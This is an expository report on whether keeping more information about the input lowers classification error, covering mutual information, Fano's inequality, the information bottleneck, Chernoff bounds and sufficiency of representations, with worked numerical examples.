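# Does retaining more information about the input lower classification error?

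## Input information, label information and error

Classification is the task of assigning a label to an input, such as an animal's name to a photograph or a diagnosis to a scan. Most modern systems do this in two stages. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the input X into a representation Z, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A classifier then predicts the label Y from Z alone. An encoder can preserve nearly all the information in the input or discard most of it. Preserving more sometimes lowers the classifier's error, but the extra information can help only if it concerns the label, the classifier can use it, and there is enough training data to learn from it.

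Formally, an encoder is a conditional distribution p(z|x). It is deterministic if it maps each input to one fixed z, and stochastic if it adds noise. The word "label" is used broadly here. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gives as examples the names of people in face images and the words spoken in speech sounds. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to language models, where X is the preceding text and Y is the text that follows.

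### Entropy, mutual information and error

The entropy of a label, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the uncertainty about it in bits. A fair coin has one bit, a coin that always lands heads has none, and K equally likely classes have log₂ K. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

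Mutual information is symmetric in its two arguments and is zero exactly when they are independent. The input information I(X;Z) is the information the representation Z carries about the input X, and the label information I(Y;Z) is the information Z carries about the label Y.

A discrete variable's information about itself is its entropy, I(X;X) = H(X), so H(X) is the most information a representation can hold about the input X. For continuous inputs this maximum is infinite, and a finite value requires noise or rounding somewhere in the encoder. Mutual information also stays the same under any smooth invertible transformation, a property central to the argument of *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019). A picture and its losslessly compressed file hold the same information about what the picture shows, however much they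 differ as inputs to a classifier.

The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier, however complex, can reach from a given input or representation. The best classifier picks the most probable label for each value of the representation Z, so the Bayes error from Z is 1 − E[max_y p(y|Z)]. This error can be above zero even when the classifier uses the full input. For example, if the true label is one bit of the input but annotators get 10% of the labels wrong at random, no classifier can match the annotated labels more than 90% of the time.

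Nobody can compute the Bayes error of a large image model directly, because that requires knowing the true distribution. Instead, researchers often train a probe, which is a simple and usually linear classifier, on a frozen representation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a probe to each layer of a network and trained the probes without changing the network. A probe's true error is never lower than the Bayes error.

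### What an encoder cannot add

The encoder has only X to work with. Label, input and representation therefore form a Markov chain, Y → X → Z, which means that once X is known, Z tells nothing further about Y: I(Y;Z|X) = 0. As Tishby and colleagues point out, this is not a modelling assumption; it follows from how Z comes about. (It does need some care with trained networks. The chain holds for new inputs, but it can fail for the training examples, since their labels influenced the encoder's weights.)

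The chain rule of mutual information splits the information that X and Z jointly carry about Y in two ways:

I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

The second term on the left is zero, so

I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data-processing inequality. No encoder can create label information, and the label information it loses is exactly what X would still reveal about the label once Z is known. Similarly, the Bayes error from Z is never below the Bayes error from X, because anyone who has X can run the encoder and apply any classifier that takes Z as input.

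A linear probe's error can fall from one layer to the next even when the layers add no label information. Alain and Bengio placed probes along a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. Test error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. Those layers added no information about the digits, but they rearranged what was there into a form that a linear classifier could use better, so a linear classifier's error does not directly measure label information.

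### Splitting input information in two

The same trick with the chain rule, applied to what Z carries about X and Y together, gives the identity on which the whole question turns. In one order the total is I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X), in the other I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y). The chain again removes I(Y;Z|X), leaving

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

Input information is label information plus whatever else the representation keeps about the input. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) calls these two parts "predictive" and "superfluous". The superfluous part is called nuisance information in this report. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this decomposition for groups of labels instead of single labels, and notes that the label need not be a deterministic function of the input.

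Label information has a much lower limit than nuisance information. It cannot exceed H(Y), which is just under ten bits for a thousand equally likely classes. Inputs usually contain far more information. In an example from Tishby and colleagues, a transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than that of the sound recording. Since I(Y;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y), any input information above I(X;Y) must be nuisance information. A representation that keeps thousands of bits about a photograph therefore keeps mostly nuisance information, whatever its accuracy.

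Whether information is nuisance depends on the task, though. A speaker's identity is nuisance information for a system that transcribes words, but label information for one that recognises speakers. Nuisance information is also not always safe to discard. If the annotators mislabel 10% of examples and the underlying bit is fair, a representation that keeps only that bit has 1 bit of input information. About 0.53 bits of this is label information and 0.47 bits is nuisance, because the annotated label doesn't fully determine the underlying bit. But a classifier needs the underlying bit, and without it, error rises from 10% to 50%.

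### An example with ten bits

Let X consist of ten fair, independent bits, and let Y be the first of them. The table compares five encoders.

| What Z keeps | Input information | Label information | Nuisance information | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| A noisy copy of the first bit, flipped 11% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 11% |
| The first bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
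| The other nine bits | 9 | 0 | 9 | 50% |
| All ten bits | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0% |

A classifier can have nine bits of information about the input and still be guessing, while half a bit about the label brings the error down to 11%. Adding one bit to the fourth encoder removes all of its error, but adding nine bits to the third doesn't change its error. Zhang and colleagues use a two-bit version in which one encoder keeps the label bit and the other keeps an unrelated bit. Both have exactly 1 bit of input information, so a training penalty that depends on I(X;Z) alone is the same for both.

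Whether an extra piece of the input adds information about the label depends on what the representation already holds. If the label is changed so that Y is 1 when the first two bits differ and 0 when they agree, either bit alone has zero label information and leaves 50% error, but the two together determine the label.

### From the ideal classifier to a trained one

Bayes error describes a classifier with unlimited flexibility and perfect knowledge of the distribution. The error of an actual trained classifier is a sum of four terms:

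- the Bayes error from X;
- the increase in Bayes error when Z replaces X;
- the gap between the Bayes error from Z and the best error within the chosen family of classifiers, for instance linear ones;
- the gap between that best error and the error of the classifier that training actually produced.

On average over training sets, none of these terms is negative. Adding information to an existing representation can reduce the second term but never increase it. The last two terms can rise or fall, which is why more label information does not guarantee fewer mistakes.

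The ten-bit example illustrates both. With the original label, we can replace the first bit with one that records whether the first and second bits differ, and keep the other nine. This change is invertible, so every information quantity stays the same and the Bayes error is still zero. But the label now depends on whether two coordinates differ, so the best linear rule gets only three of the four equally likely combinations right, an error of 25%. Tschannen and colleagues produced the same effect on images of digits by training invertible encoders to make linear classification hard. The encoders preserved all the information about the input, yet linear classifiers were less accurate on their outputs than on raw pixels.

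With all ten bits restored, the effect of training data can be seen in a learner who knows that the label equals one of the bits, but not which. The learner collects labelled examples and picks at random among the bits that have matched the label every time. Each irrelevant bit matches all n examples by chance with probability 1/2ⁿ. After three examples, about one of the nine irrelevant bits still matches, on average, and the learner's expected error on new inputs is about 21%. After ten examples it is about 0.2%. A learner given only the first bit makes no errors from the start. Nuisance information therefore raises this learner's error substantially when examples are scarce, but very little after ten examples.

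This problem is usually measured by the generalisation gap, the difference between error on new data and error on the training data. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, review theory that bounds the gap by quantities that grow with input information. Foggo and Yu (2020), in *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures*, describe a related trade-off in which label information rises with I(X;Z) until the possible loss from learning on a finite sample, which also grows with I(X;Z), offsets the gain. Because their argument relies on an upper bound on that loss, it shows that extra input information makes a larger loss possible, but not that the loss occurs.

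### Two opposed principles

Researchers have used these quantities to design encoders in two opposite ways. The older is InfoMax, which Ralph Linsker, a researcher at IBM, proposed in 1987 and 1988 as an account of how layered perceptual networks might organise themselves. InfoMax selects, from a set of allowed mappings, the one whose output has the highest mutual information with its input in the presence of noise. The method needs constraints. In the simplest model in *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems*, unlimited connection weights would make the information unlimited, so Linsker fixes the sum of their squares. The best linear filter then concentrates its gain on the input frequencies with the most variance and may give the weakest none. The calculation doesn't use labels, so the filter could discard a weak frequency even if the label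 depended on it.

The information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues goes the other way. It keeps information about Y and squeezes out the rest by minimising

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets the value of a bit of label information relative to the cost of a bit of input information. At β = 0 the best encoder maps every input to a single point; as β grows, the representation becomes as detailed as the label requires. Substituting the identity above turns the objective into I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1) I(Y;Z). So the bottleneck penalises nuisance information directly, and it rewards label information only when β exceeds 1.

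In the ten-bit example, any β above 1 makes the first bit alone the best representation, whereas InfoMax would keep all ten. If the encoder may keep only nine, InfoMax ranks the ten possible sets equally, since each holds 9 bits of input information. Nine of those sets allow perfect classification, but the one without the first bit is useless for classification.

This comparison favors the bottleneck because it assumes the label is known. Tishby and colleagues assume access to the joint distribution of X and Y, whereas InfoMax needs only inputs, which are usually much cheaper to collect than labels. Federici and colleagues show that, without labels, it is not possible to safely discard information from a representation unless one makes a further assumption about the task. Designers who have not yet chosen an encoder's tasks have good reason to make it keep a lot of information about the input.

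## How information limits the achievable error

If an encoder keeps too little information about the input, no classifier can avoid mistakes, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the error. The Bayes error also has an upper bound, but it depends on how much information the representation keeps about the label. Information about the input alone gives almost no upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is wide enough that a representation with more information about the label can have the higher error.

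### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty about the label can remain when a classifier has a given error. Robert Fano proposed it in 1952 and formally published it in 1961, according to *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (Hu and Xing, 2013).

Suppose a classifier reads Z and guesses one of K classes, and let e be the probability that the guess is wrong. Let E equal 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right. The chain rule gives two expressions for the uncertainty about E and Y together once Z is known:

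H(Y|Z) + H(E|Y,Z) = H(E|Z) + H(Y|E,Z)

Three of these terms are easy to bound.

- H(E|Y,Z) is zero, because anyone who knows Z can work out the guess, and anyone who also knows the label can check it.
- H(E|Z) is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e, which is h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).
- H(Y|E,Z) is at most e log₂(K − 1). When the guess is right, the label is known. When it is wrong, which happens with probability e, the label is one of the K − 1 other classes.

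Together they give Fano's inequality:

H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

The right-hand side grows as e rises from zero to 1 − 1/K, the error of a blind guess among K equally likely classes, so any uncertainty left in the label forces some minimum error. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) states that the Bayes error equals this minimum exactly when, for every value of Z, the best guess is right with the same probability 1 − e and the other classes share the remaining probability equally.

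### Too little input information forces error

The uncertainty H(Y|Z) is H(Y) − I(Y;Z), and label information never exceeds input information. Putting both into Fano's inequality gives a limit that involves only input information:

H(Y) − I(X;Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

With ten equally likely classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. If an encoder keeps 2 bits about the input, at least 1.32 bits of uncertainty about the label remain, and solving the inequality for e gives a minimum error of about 19%. Textbook versions often replace h(e) with its largest value, 1, which makes the inequality easy to solve by hand but gives a minimum of only 10% here. The 19% is attainable. If the input is the label itself, an encoder can pass it on correctly 81% of the time and otherwise substitute one of the nine other classes at random. This keeps 2 bits, and the best classifier is wrong 19% of the time.

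Once input information reaches H(Y), the left-hand side is zero or less, and the inequality holds for any error rate, including zero. The inequality never guarantees low error, because everything the representation keeps may be nuisance information. In that case, the error with ten equally likely classes would still be 90%.

The one exception is an encoder that keeps almost all the information about the input. The label information it loses, I(X;Y|Z), cannot exceed H(X|Z). For a discrete input, H(X|Z) equals H(X) − I(X;Z), so an encoder that loses a tenth of a bit about the input loses at most a tenth of a bit about the label. This guarantee is of little practical use because an image may contain millions of bits, and an encoder that discards just one of them could be discarding the label.

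### The highest error that label information allows

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved a limit from above:

Bayes error ≤ H(Y|Z)/2, with H(Y|Z) in bits

Their proof for two classes starts with a single value of Z. Let p be the probability of the less likely class given that value. The best guess is then wrong with probability p, and the remaining uncertainty is h(p). Since h(p) is concave and rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/2, it never falls below the straight line 2p between those points. Hence p ≤ h(p)/2 for each value of Z, and averaging over Z gives the bound.

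For more than two classes, the proof uses induction. It merges the most likely class with one other, applies the bound for one class fewer, and then applies the two-class bound to telling the merged pair apart. The uncertainties of the two steps add up to the total uncertainty, and their errors add up to the total error.

The factor of one half is exact for up to one bit of remaining uncertainty, but too loose beyond that. With 2 bits remaining, it allows an error of 100%, although a classifier that picks the most likely class does better. Feder and Merhav (1994) derived a tight upper bound to go with Fano's lower one in *Relations between entropy and error probability*. When a representation narrows the label down to k equally likely classes, the uncertainty is log₂ k and the error is 1 − 1/k. Plotting these points for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on and joining neighbouring points with straight lines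 gives the highest Bayes error for each level of uncertainty. With 2 bits remaining, it is 75%. Hu and Xing credit V. A. Kovalevskij with the first bound of this form, in 1965.

For ten equally likely classes, the two bounds give the following range.

| Label information | Lowest possible Bayes error | Highest possible Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 42% | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 59% |
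| 3 | 3% | 16% |
| 3.32 | 0% | 0% |

Both the lowest and the highest error in each row are attainable. An encoder that sorts the ten classes into two groups of five and records only the group keeps 1 bit and leaves 80% error, since the classifier must guess among five classes. A noisy copy of the label that also keeps 1 bit leaves 42% error. If the first column listed information about the input instead, the lowest errors would stay the same, but the highest would be 90% in every row.

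Fano's inequality can also be loose when some classes are much rarer than others. Suppose two of ten classes each cover almost half of the examples and the other eight share the small remainder. A representation with no information leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty about the class. Fano's inequality with K = 10 then gives a lower bound of 14% on the error, but the true error is about 50%. The bound is loose because it allows for mistakes spread evenly over nine wrong classes, which cannot happen when eight of the classes are so rare.

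Ho and Verdú's *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability* (2010) removed this slack with a tight upper bound on the remaining uncertainty for a given error and label distribution. The paper also covers labels with infinitely many possible values, for which log₂(K − 1) is infinite and therefore useless. *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations* (Silva, Tobar and colleagues, 2024) builds a weak form of sufficiency on Ho and Verdú's result and uses the result to derive the least label information compatible with a given error. This minimum is a case of the rate-distortion function, which gives the fewest bits needed to describe something with an acceptable rate of mistakes.

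### When more label information goes with more error

Even tight bounds allow a range of errors for each amount of label information, so a representation with more label information can still have a higher error than one with less. For example, the label could be a fair coin toss, with two representations that record it differently.

| What Z records | Label information | Remaining uncertainty | Lowest and highest error for that uncertainty | Bayes error |
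|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label, flipped 11% of the time | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 11% to 25% | 11% |
| The label, erased 40% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8% to 20% | 20% |

The second representation contains more information about the label than the first, but its error is nearly twice as high. When it records an erasure, the classifier has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the overall error is 20%.

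For the same average uncertainty, flipping gives the lowest error the bounds allow and erasure gives the highest. Flipping meets the condition for equality in Fano's inequality because every reading leaves the same 11% doubt. With erasure, each reading leaves either no doubt or complete doubt, the two points where the curve h(p) touches the straight line in Hellman and Raviv's proof. In general, a given average uncertainty produces the least error when the doubt is spread evenly across readings, and the most when it is concentrated in a few readings that leave complete doubt.

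For a balanced binary label, the lowest achievable error is at most half the uncertainty about the label that remains, measured in bits. A representation must therefore retain at least 0.78 bits of label information to guarantee that an error of 11% or less is achievable. A representation with more label information can still have a higher error than one with less. For example, a representation that erases the label 40% of the time retains 0.6 bits and has a 20% error, while one that flips the label 11% of the time retains about 0.5 bits and has an 11% error. This reversal can't occur if one representation is computed from the other, but here neither can be. Replacing each erasure with a coin toss produces a label that is flipped 20% of the time, not 11%, and a flipped label gives no sign of which readings to erase.

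The size of the reversal also depends on the third output, which marks an erasure. Hu and Xing derive a tighter upper bound for binary labels when the output has only two values. For a balanced label with 0.4 bits of uncertainty remaining, their formula gives a maximum error of about 10%, half the error that erasure produces. Smaller reversals are still possible with two values. For example, a representation that is always correct on one class and wrong on the other a quarter of the time carries 0.55 bits and has 12.5% error, which is higher than the error of the flipped label that carries 0.5 bits.

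The better representation depends on whether the classifier may decline to answer. Hellman and Raviv also consider a classifier that declines when its confidence is below a threshold. With a threshold of 85%, a classifier using the flipped label always answers and is wrong 11% of the time, while one using the erased label answers 60% of the time and is never wrong. A doctor who can order another test might well prefer the erased label.

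Shannon's entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes, whereas the Bayes error depends only on the largest. Sason and Verdú use the Arimoto-Rényi conditional entropies, a family indexed by an order α. Order 1 is Shannon's, and higher orders give more weight to the most likely class. In one of their examples, with three classes, the true minimum error is 46.7%. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 40%, and their generalisation raises it to 42.5% at order 2, 44.8% at order 4 and 46.7% at order 50. At infinite order the entropy determines the error exactly, but it is then equivalent to the Bayes error and just as hard to compute for a real image model.

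### Many observations and the Chernoff bottleneck

Erasure causes more errors than flipping when the classifier receives one reading of the label, but fewer when it receives two or more independent readings. With two readings, the error under flipping is still 11%, because the classifier has to guess when they disagree. The error under erasure drops to 8%, because the classifier has to guess only when both readings are erased. With five readings, the error is 1.1% under flipping and 0.5% under erasure.

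For a binary label and n independent readings, the error shrinks roughly as e^(−nC), where C is the Chernoff information between the distributions of Z under the two labels:

C = max over 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 of −ln Σ p(z|Y=0)^s p(z|Y=1)^(1−s)

The sum runs over the values of Z and measures how much the two distributions overlap. C is 0.47 for the flipped label and 0.92 for the erased one, so when the number of readings is large, the flipped label needs about twice as many to reach the same error.

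Tang and Han (2026), in *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck*, choose the encoder that maximises the Chernoff information C under a limit on input information, I(X;Z) ≤ R, whereas the information bottleneck maximises label information under the same limit. They apply the same encoder to each observation separately, as when several sensors each send a short message to a central classifier.

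One of their theorems shows that retaining more information about the input helps only up to a limit. Two inputs are equivalent if they are equally strong evidence about the label, and V records only which group of equivalent inputs X belongs to. The best achievable C rises strictly with the budget R until R reaches H(V), then stays at its value for the uncompressed input. In one of their examples, the input has 1.97 bits of entropy and H(V) is 1.57 bits, so retaining the last 0.4 bits does not improve the decision.

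Tang and Han also compare the two bottlenecks. If the information-bottleneck encoder does not reach the best C, the Chernoff encoder has the lower error for all sufficiently large n. For a single observation, the information bottleneck by definition retains at least as much label information as the Chernoff encoder. Tang and Han tested how many observations the Chernoff encoder needs before it has the lower error, using an artificial input with four possible values and limits of 0.02 to 0.19 bits of input information per observation. The information bottleneck had the lower error for up to 3 observations at the highest limit and up to 23 at the lowest, while the error was still around 20% or more. To reach lower errors, the Chernoff encoder needed 18–25% fewer observations. At the lowest limit, for example, it reached 1% error after 180 observations, while the information bottleneck needed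 228.

The Chernoff and information bottleneck encoders both mostly send one of two messages, one of which is evidence for the label Y = 1. The Chernoff encoder sends that message rarely, and only for an input that is 145 times more likely under Y = 1 than under the other label. The information bottleneck encoder sends it more often, but its message is only 3 to 5 times more likely under Y = 1. Frequent weak evidence is better for a decision based on one observation, while rare strong evidence is better for a decision based on many.

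The information bottleneck does not guarantee lower error, even for one observation. When Tang and Han made one label nine times as common as the other, the bottleneck encoder still retained more information about the label than the Chernoff encoder, but its error was higher from the first observation to the fifth. After four observations, its error was 3.4%, compared with 2.3% for the Chernoff encoder.

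How much this matters in practice is less clear. Tang and Han chose an input with extreme likelihood ratios because the two methods nearly coincide when the ratios are moderate. Their theory also covers only binary labels with known distributions. They tested the Chernoff encoder on real text by sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and medicine, compressing each word separately. Keeping 17% of each word's entropy preserved 90% of C, and accuracy was close to the uncompressed classifier's. But on actual posts, with or without compression, the error levelled off near 2% instead of shrinking exponentially, because the words in a post are not independent given its topic.

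### Choosing the loss before the encoder

Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, start from the decision itself. They suppose that someone uses Z to choose an action and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the true label. The value of the representation is the drop in expected loss that it makes possible:

value of Z = (lowest expected loss without Z) − (lowest expected loss with Z)

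Decision theorists call this the expected value of sample information. If the action is to state a probability for each class and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, the value equals the label information I(Y;Z). The ordinary information bottleneck is therefore the special case for logarithmic loss. If the action is to name a class and every mistake has a loss of 1, the value is the reduction in Bayes error. The flipped label then has a value of 0.39 and the erased label 0.30, which ranks them correctly for a single decision.

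The encoder minimises I(X;Z) − β × (value of Z), so it still penalises input information and only the reward term has changed. The algorithm updates three things in turn: the probability of each outcome of Z, the prediction attached to each outcome, and the encoder, which sends an input more often to outcomes whose predictions suit it. No step increases the objective, but the algorithm can stop before reaching the best solution. It also requires the joint distribution of X and Y. The paper's numerical example compares logarithmic with squared-error loss on a distribution with three inputs and three labels. The two losses lead to different encoders at the same input information, but the example does not test classification error.

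Rewarding only the reduction in error has its own drawback, as one of Hu and Xing's examples shows. Two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40%. The representation only flags a third of the examples from the first class and none from the second, which gives 0.17 bits of label information. The two classes are equally common among the unflagged examples, so the error is 40%, the same as for always guessing the first class. Under a loss that counts mistakes, the flag therefore has no benefit, and an encoder penalized for keeping input information would discard it. Yet two such flags, independent within each class, would reduce the error to 27%.

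## What a representation must keep for optimal classification

To allow the lowest possible error, a representation must keep enough about the input to identify the most probable class. This can be much less than the information the input carries about the label. The amount needed depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. An encoder that keeps only what one task requires can make another task impossible.

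### When one representation comes from another

Suppose a representation Z₁ is computed from another representation Z₂ alone, perhaps with added noise. Anyone who has Z₂ can compute Z₁, so Z₁ cannot contain more information about the input or the label than Z₂, and it cannot have a lower Bayes error. For example, Z₁ could be the network layer after Z₂, or a rounded copy of Z₂.

This argument works for any decision about the label, however the possible mistakes are weighted. The converse is that if one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision, adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved this for two hypotheses, which corresponds to a binary label. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proved the general result, Blackwell's theorem, without restricting it to finitely many outcomes.

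Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state the theorem in terms of garbling. Z₁ is a garbling of Z₂ if some random rule λ turns Z₂ into a variable with the same distribution as Z₁ for every label:

p(z₁|y) = Σ λ(z₁|z₂) p(z₂|y) for every y, summing over z₂

Z₂ is at least as good as Z₁ for every decision exactly when Z₁ is a garbling of Z₂, meaning that Z₁ can be generated from Z₂ by a fixed, possibly random, rule. This rule cannot depend on the label, so the same rule must work for every label value (*Transitional Conditional Independence*, 2021).

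If neither representation is a garbling of the other, then by the theorem each is better for at least one decision, so no single score can rank them for all purposes. The two noisy labels compared earlier, one flipped 11% of the time and the other erased 40% of the time, are an example. For binary labels, Blackwell's order depends only on false alarms (predicting 1 when the label is 0) and misses (predicting 0 when it is 1). If no false alarms are acceptable, a classifier that reads the erased label misses 40% of the 1s, while one that reads the flipped label can never predict 1, so it misses them all. If 11% false alarms are acceptable, the classifier that reads the flipped label misses 11% of the 1s and the one that reads the erased label misses 29%.

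The erased label has more label information than the flipped one however common each class is. Rauh and colleagues call such a source "more capable", but show that it still isn't better for every decision. In their example with three classes, A, B and C, one representation has 0.66 bits of label information and the other 0.31. The more informative one also has the lower Bayes error, 37.5% against 50%. But suppose a person must choose between two actions, where the first earns a point if the class is B, the second earns a point if it is C, and neither earns anything if it is A. The less informative representation then earns 0.5 points on average and the more informative one only 0.375, because the more informative one is good at identifying class A, which doesn't affect the payoff, and worse at detecting class B. When Blackwell's order fails, Le Cam's deficiency measures by how much.

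### Keeping the information or keeping the decision

A representation is computed from the input, so the input is at least as good for every decision. A representation is sufficient if it is just as good as the input. Sufficiency has two common formal definitions.

- **Informational sufficiency** means that the representation keeps all the label information: I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y). *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) uses the equivalent condition I(X;Y|Z) = 0.
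- **Operational sufficiency** means that the Bayes error from Z equals the Bayes error from X.

A representation Z that keeps all the information the input X has about the label (informational sufficiency) also allows optimal classification (operational sufficiency). Each class has the same probability given Z as given X, so the best guess is the same.

The reverse is false. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a simple example in which two inputs have label 1 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95. The best guess is 1 for both, so an encoder can merge them without affecting accuracy. The numbers below assume that these are the only two inputs and that they are equally likely.

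| | Inputs kept apart | Inputs merged |
|---|---|---|
| Label information | 0.17 bits | 0 bits |
| Bayes error | 25% | 25% |
| Best estimate of the probability that Y = 1 | 55% or 95% | 75% |
| Lowest average log loss | 0.64 bits | 0.81 bits |

Merging the two inputs destroys all the label information without lowering accuracy, but it makes the probability estimates worse. The best available estimate is now 20 percentage points too high for one input and 20 points too low for the other. A doctor who operates only when a disease is at least 80% likely would operate on half of these patients if the inputs were kept apart and on none if they were merged.

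### Weak sufficiency

Silva and colleagues looked for an information condition closer to what classification needs. Let D be the best guess of the label from the full input. A representation is weakly sufficient if, given Z, the guess D provides no further information about the label:

I(D;Y|Z) = 0

Informational sufficiency implies this condition, because D is a function of X. In the example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, D is always 1 and provides no information, so even the merged representation is weakly sufficient.

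Their main theorem is that weak sufficiency implies operational sufficiency. For a representation Z with finitely many values, the proof groups inputs by their value of Z and compares guessing the label from Z alone with guessing it from Z and D. Adding D lowers the error to the Bayes error from X, so the average drop in error equals the accuracy lost by using Z instead of X. D also adds an average of I(D;Y|Z) bits of information about the label. The Ho–Verdú bound gives the minimum information needed for a given drop in error. With two classes, a drop of 10 percentage points requires at least 0.029 bits, which is h(0.5) − h(0.4). If D adds no information about the label, it therefore cannot lower the error, so Z already allows the same accuracy as X.

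The theorem also covers sequences of encoders for which I(D;Y|Z) only approaches zero. Silva and colleagues show that if knowing D lowers the error within a group by a given amount, D must provide at least some minimum positive amount of information about Y there, whatever the group's class probabilities. If the lost accuracy did not shrink to zero, some encoders arbitrarily late in the sequence would still place a fixed share of inputs in groups where D lowers the error by a fixed amount, so I(D;Y|Z) could not approach zero. For continuous representations, the proof uses finely rounded copies with almost the same I(D;Y|Z). The error of these copies approaches the optimum, so the error of the originals must too.

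The converse holds if the best guess is unique for almost every input. Every disagreement with D then raises the expected error, so a representation that approaches the optimal error must lead to the same guesses as D on almost all inputs. The representation therefore nearly determines D, so D adds almost no information to it.

The equivalence can fail when two labels are equally likely. Suppose the label is certain to be 1 for half of the inputs and is a fair coin toss for the rest. Always guessing 1 gives the Bayes error of 25%, so an empty representation is operationally sufficient. But if D resolves ties in favour of 0, it identifies which half an input belongs to and so carries 0.31 bits of information about the label. The empty representation carries none, so it is not weakly sufficient.

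Informational sufficiency can require considerably more than weak sufficiency. In another example from Silva and colleagues, two classes are equally likely, and X is normally distributed with mean K for one class and −K for the other. The best guess depends only on the sign of X. An encoder that records only the sign, which is the limit of the sequence they study, is weakly and operationally sufficient, but it loses information about the label because a value far from zero is stronger evidence than one close to it. If K equals the standard deviation, the Bayes error is 16% with or without the encoder, but the sign keeps only about 0.37 of the 0.49 bits of information that X carries about the label.

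Silva and colleagues also ran simulations with four equally likely classes, each centred in one quadrant of a plane. They divided the plane into between 10 and 1,000 cells, and the representation recorded which cell the input fell in. One division concentrated its lines near the axes, which are the boundaries of the best classifier. It never came close to keeping all the label information, yet its error was almost optimal with 20 or more cells. A regular grid and a division into cells with equal numbers of samples both came close to keeping all the label information, but had higher errors. Between 50 and 400 cells, the equal-count division kept more label information than the grid but had a slightly higher error. I(D;Y|Z) matched the order of the errors better than label information did.

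Nobody can use I(D;Y|Z) directly to choose an encoder, because D depends on the unknown distribution. But partial knowledge of the best rule can be enough. If rotating an input about the origin never changes the best guess, the input's distance from the origin determines D. A representation that keeps all the label information in that distance is then operationally sufficient. In a simulation with three classes that differed only in their spread around the origin, dividing the inputs into ten cells by distance kept more of this information than any general-purpose division into 1,000 cells.

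### What the loss function requires

Operational sufficiency treats all mistakes as equally bad. Sevetlidis extends the idea to any loss function, which assigns a penalty to each combination of action and true label. A representation Z is Bayes-sufficient for a loss if some rule that uses only Z chooses an optimal action for almost every input. When the optimal action is unique, inputs can be grouped by their optimal action, and Sevetlidis calls this grouping the Bayes quotient. A Bayes-sufficient representation may divide these groups further but must not merge inputs from different groups.

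Here is what four losses require for a binary label.

| Loss | What the representation must keep | Can it merge inputs with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| Every mistake costs the same | Which class is more probable | Yes |
| A false 1 costs four times as much as a false 0 | Whether the probability of 1 is above 80% | No |
| Squared error of a stated probability (Brier loss) | The probability of 1 | No |
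| Log loss of a stated probability | The probability of 1 | No |

With equal costs, Bayes sufficiency is the same as operational sufficiency. With log loss, it is the same as informational sufficiency, because the representation must preserve the probability of every class. When an input has several optimal actions, the grouping of inputs may no longer be unique, and an encoder may merge any inputs that all share an optimal action.

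Sevetlidis illustrates this with an artificial distribution. A sign S, which is +1 or −1, determines the more probable class, and a level T from 1 to 5 determines how probable it is: 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95%. All ten combinations are equally likely. The Bayes error is 25% whether a representation keeps only S or both S and T, but the lowest possible log loss is 0.81 bits with S alone and 0.73 bits with both. Adding an irrelevant variable with seven possible values to S and T changes neither the Bayes error nor the lowest possible log loss. But with 10,000 training examples, it raised the trained predictor's log loss from 0.728 to 0.732 bits, because the predictor had to estimate probabilities for 70 combinations instead of ten.

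He then trained neural encoders on continuous inputs in which S was easy to detect and T harder, with noise and irrelevant variation added. Some encoders learned to predict the more probable class and others the probability itself. Each kind had a narrow and a wide version. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on the frozen encoders, averaged over 30 runs. A probe that identifies S perfectly and guesses T at random gets both right 20% of the time.

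| Encoder | Accuracy for S | Accuracy for S and T together |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the class, narrow | 100% | 21% |
| Trained on the class, wide | 100% | 37% |
| Trained on the probability, narrow | 99.9% | 48% |
| Trained on the probability, wide | 100% | 58% |
| Random weights, wide | 86% | 32% |

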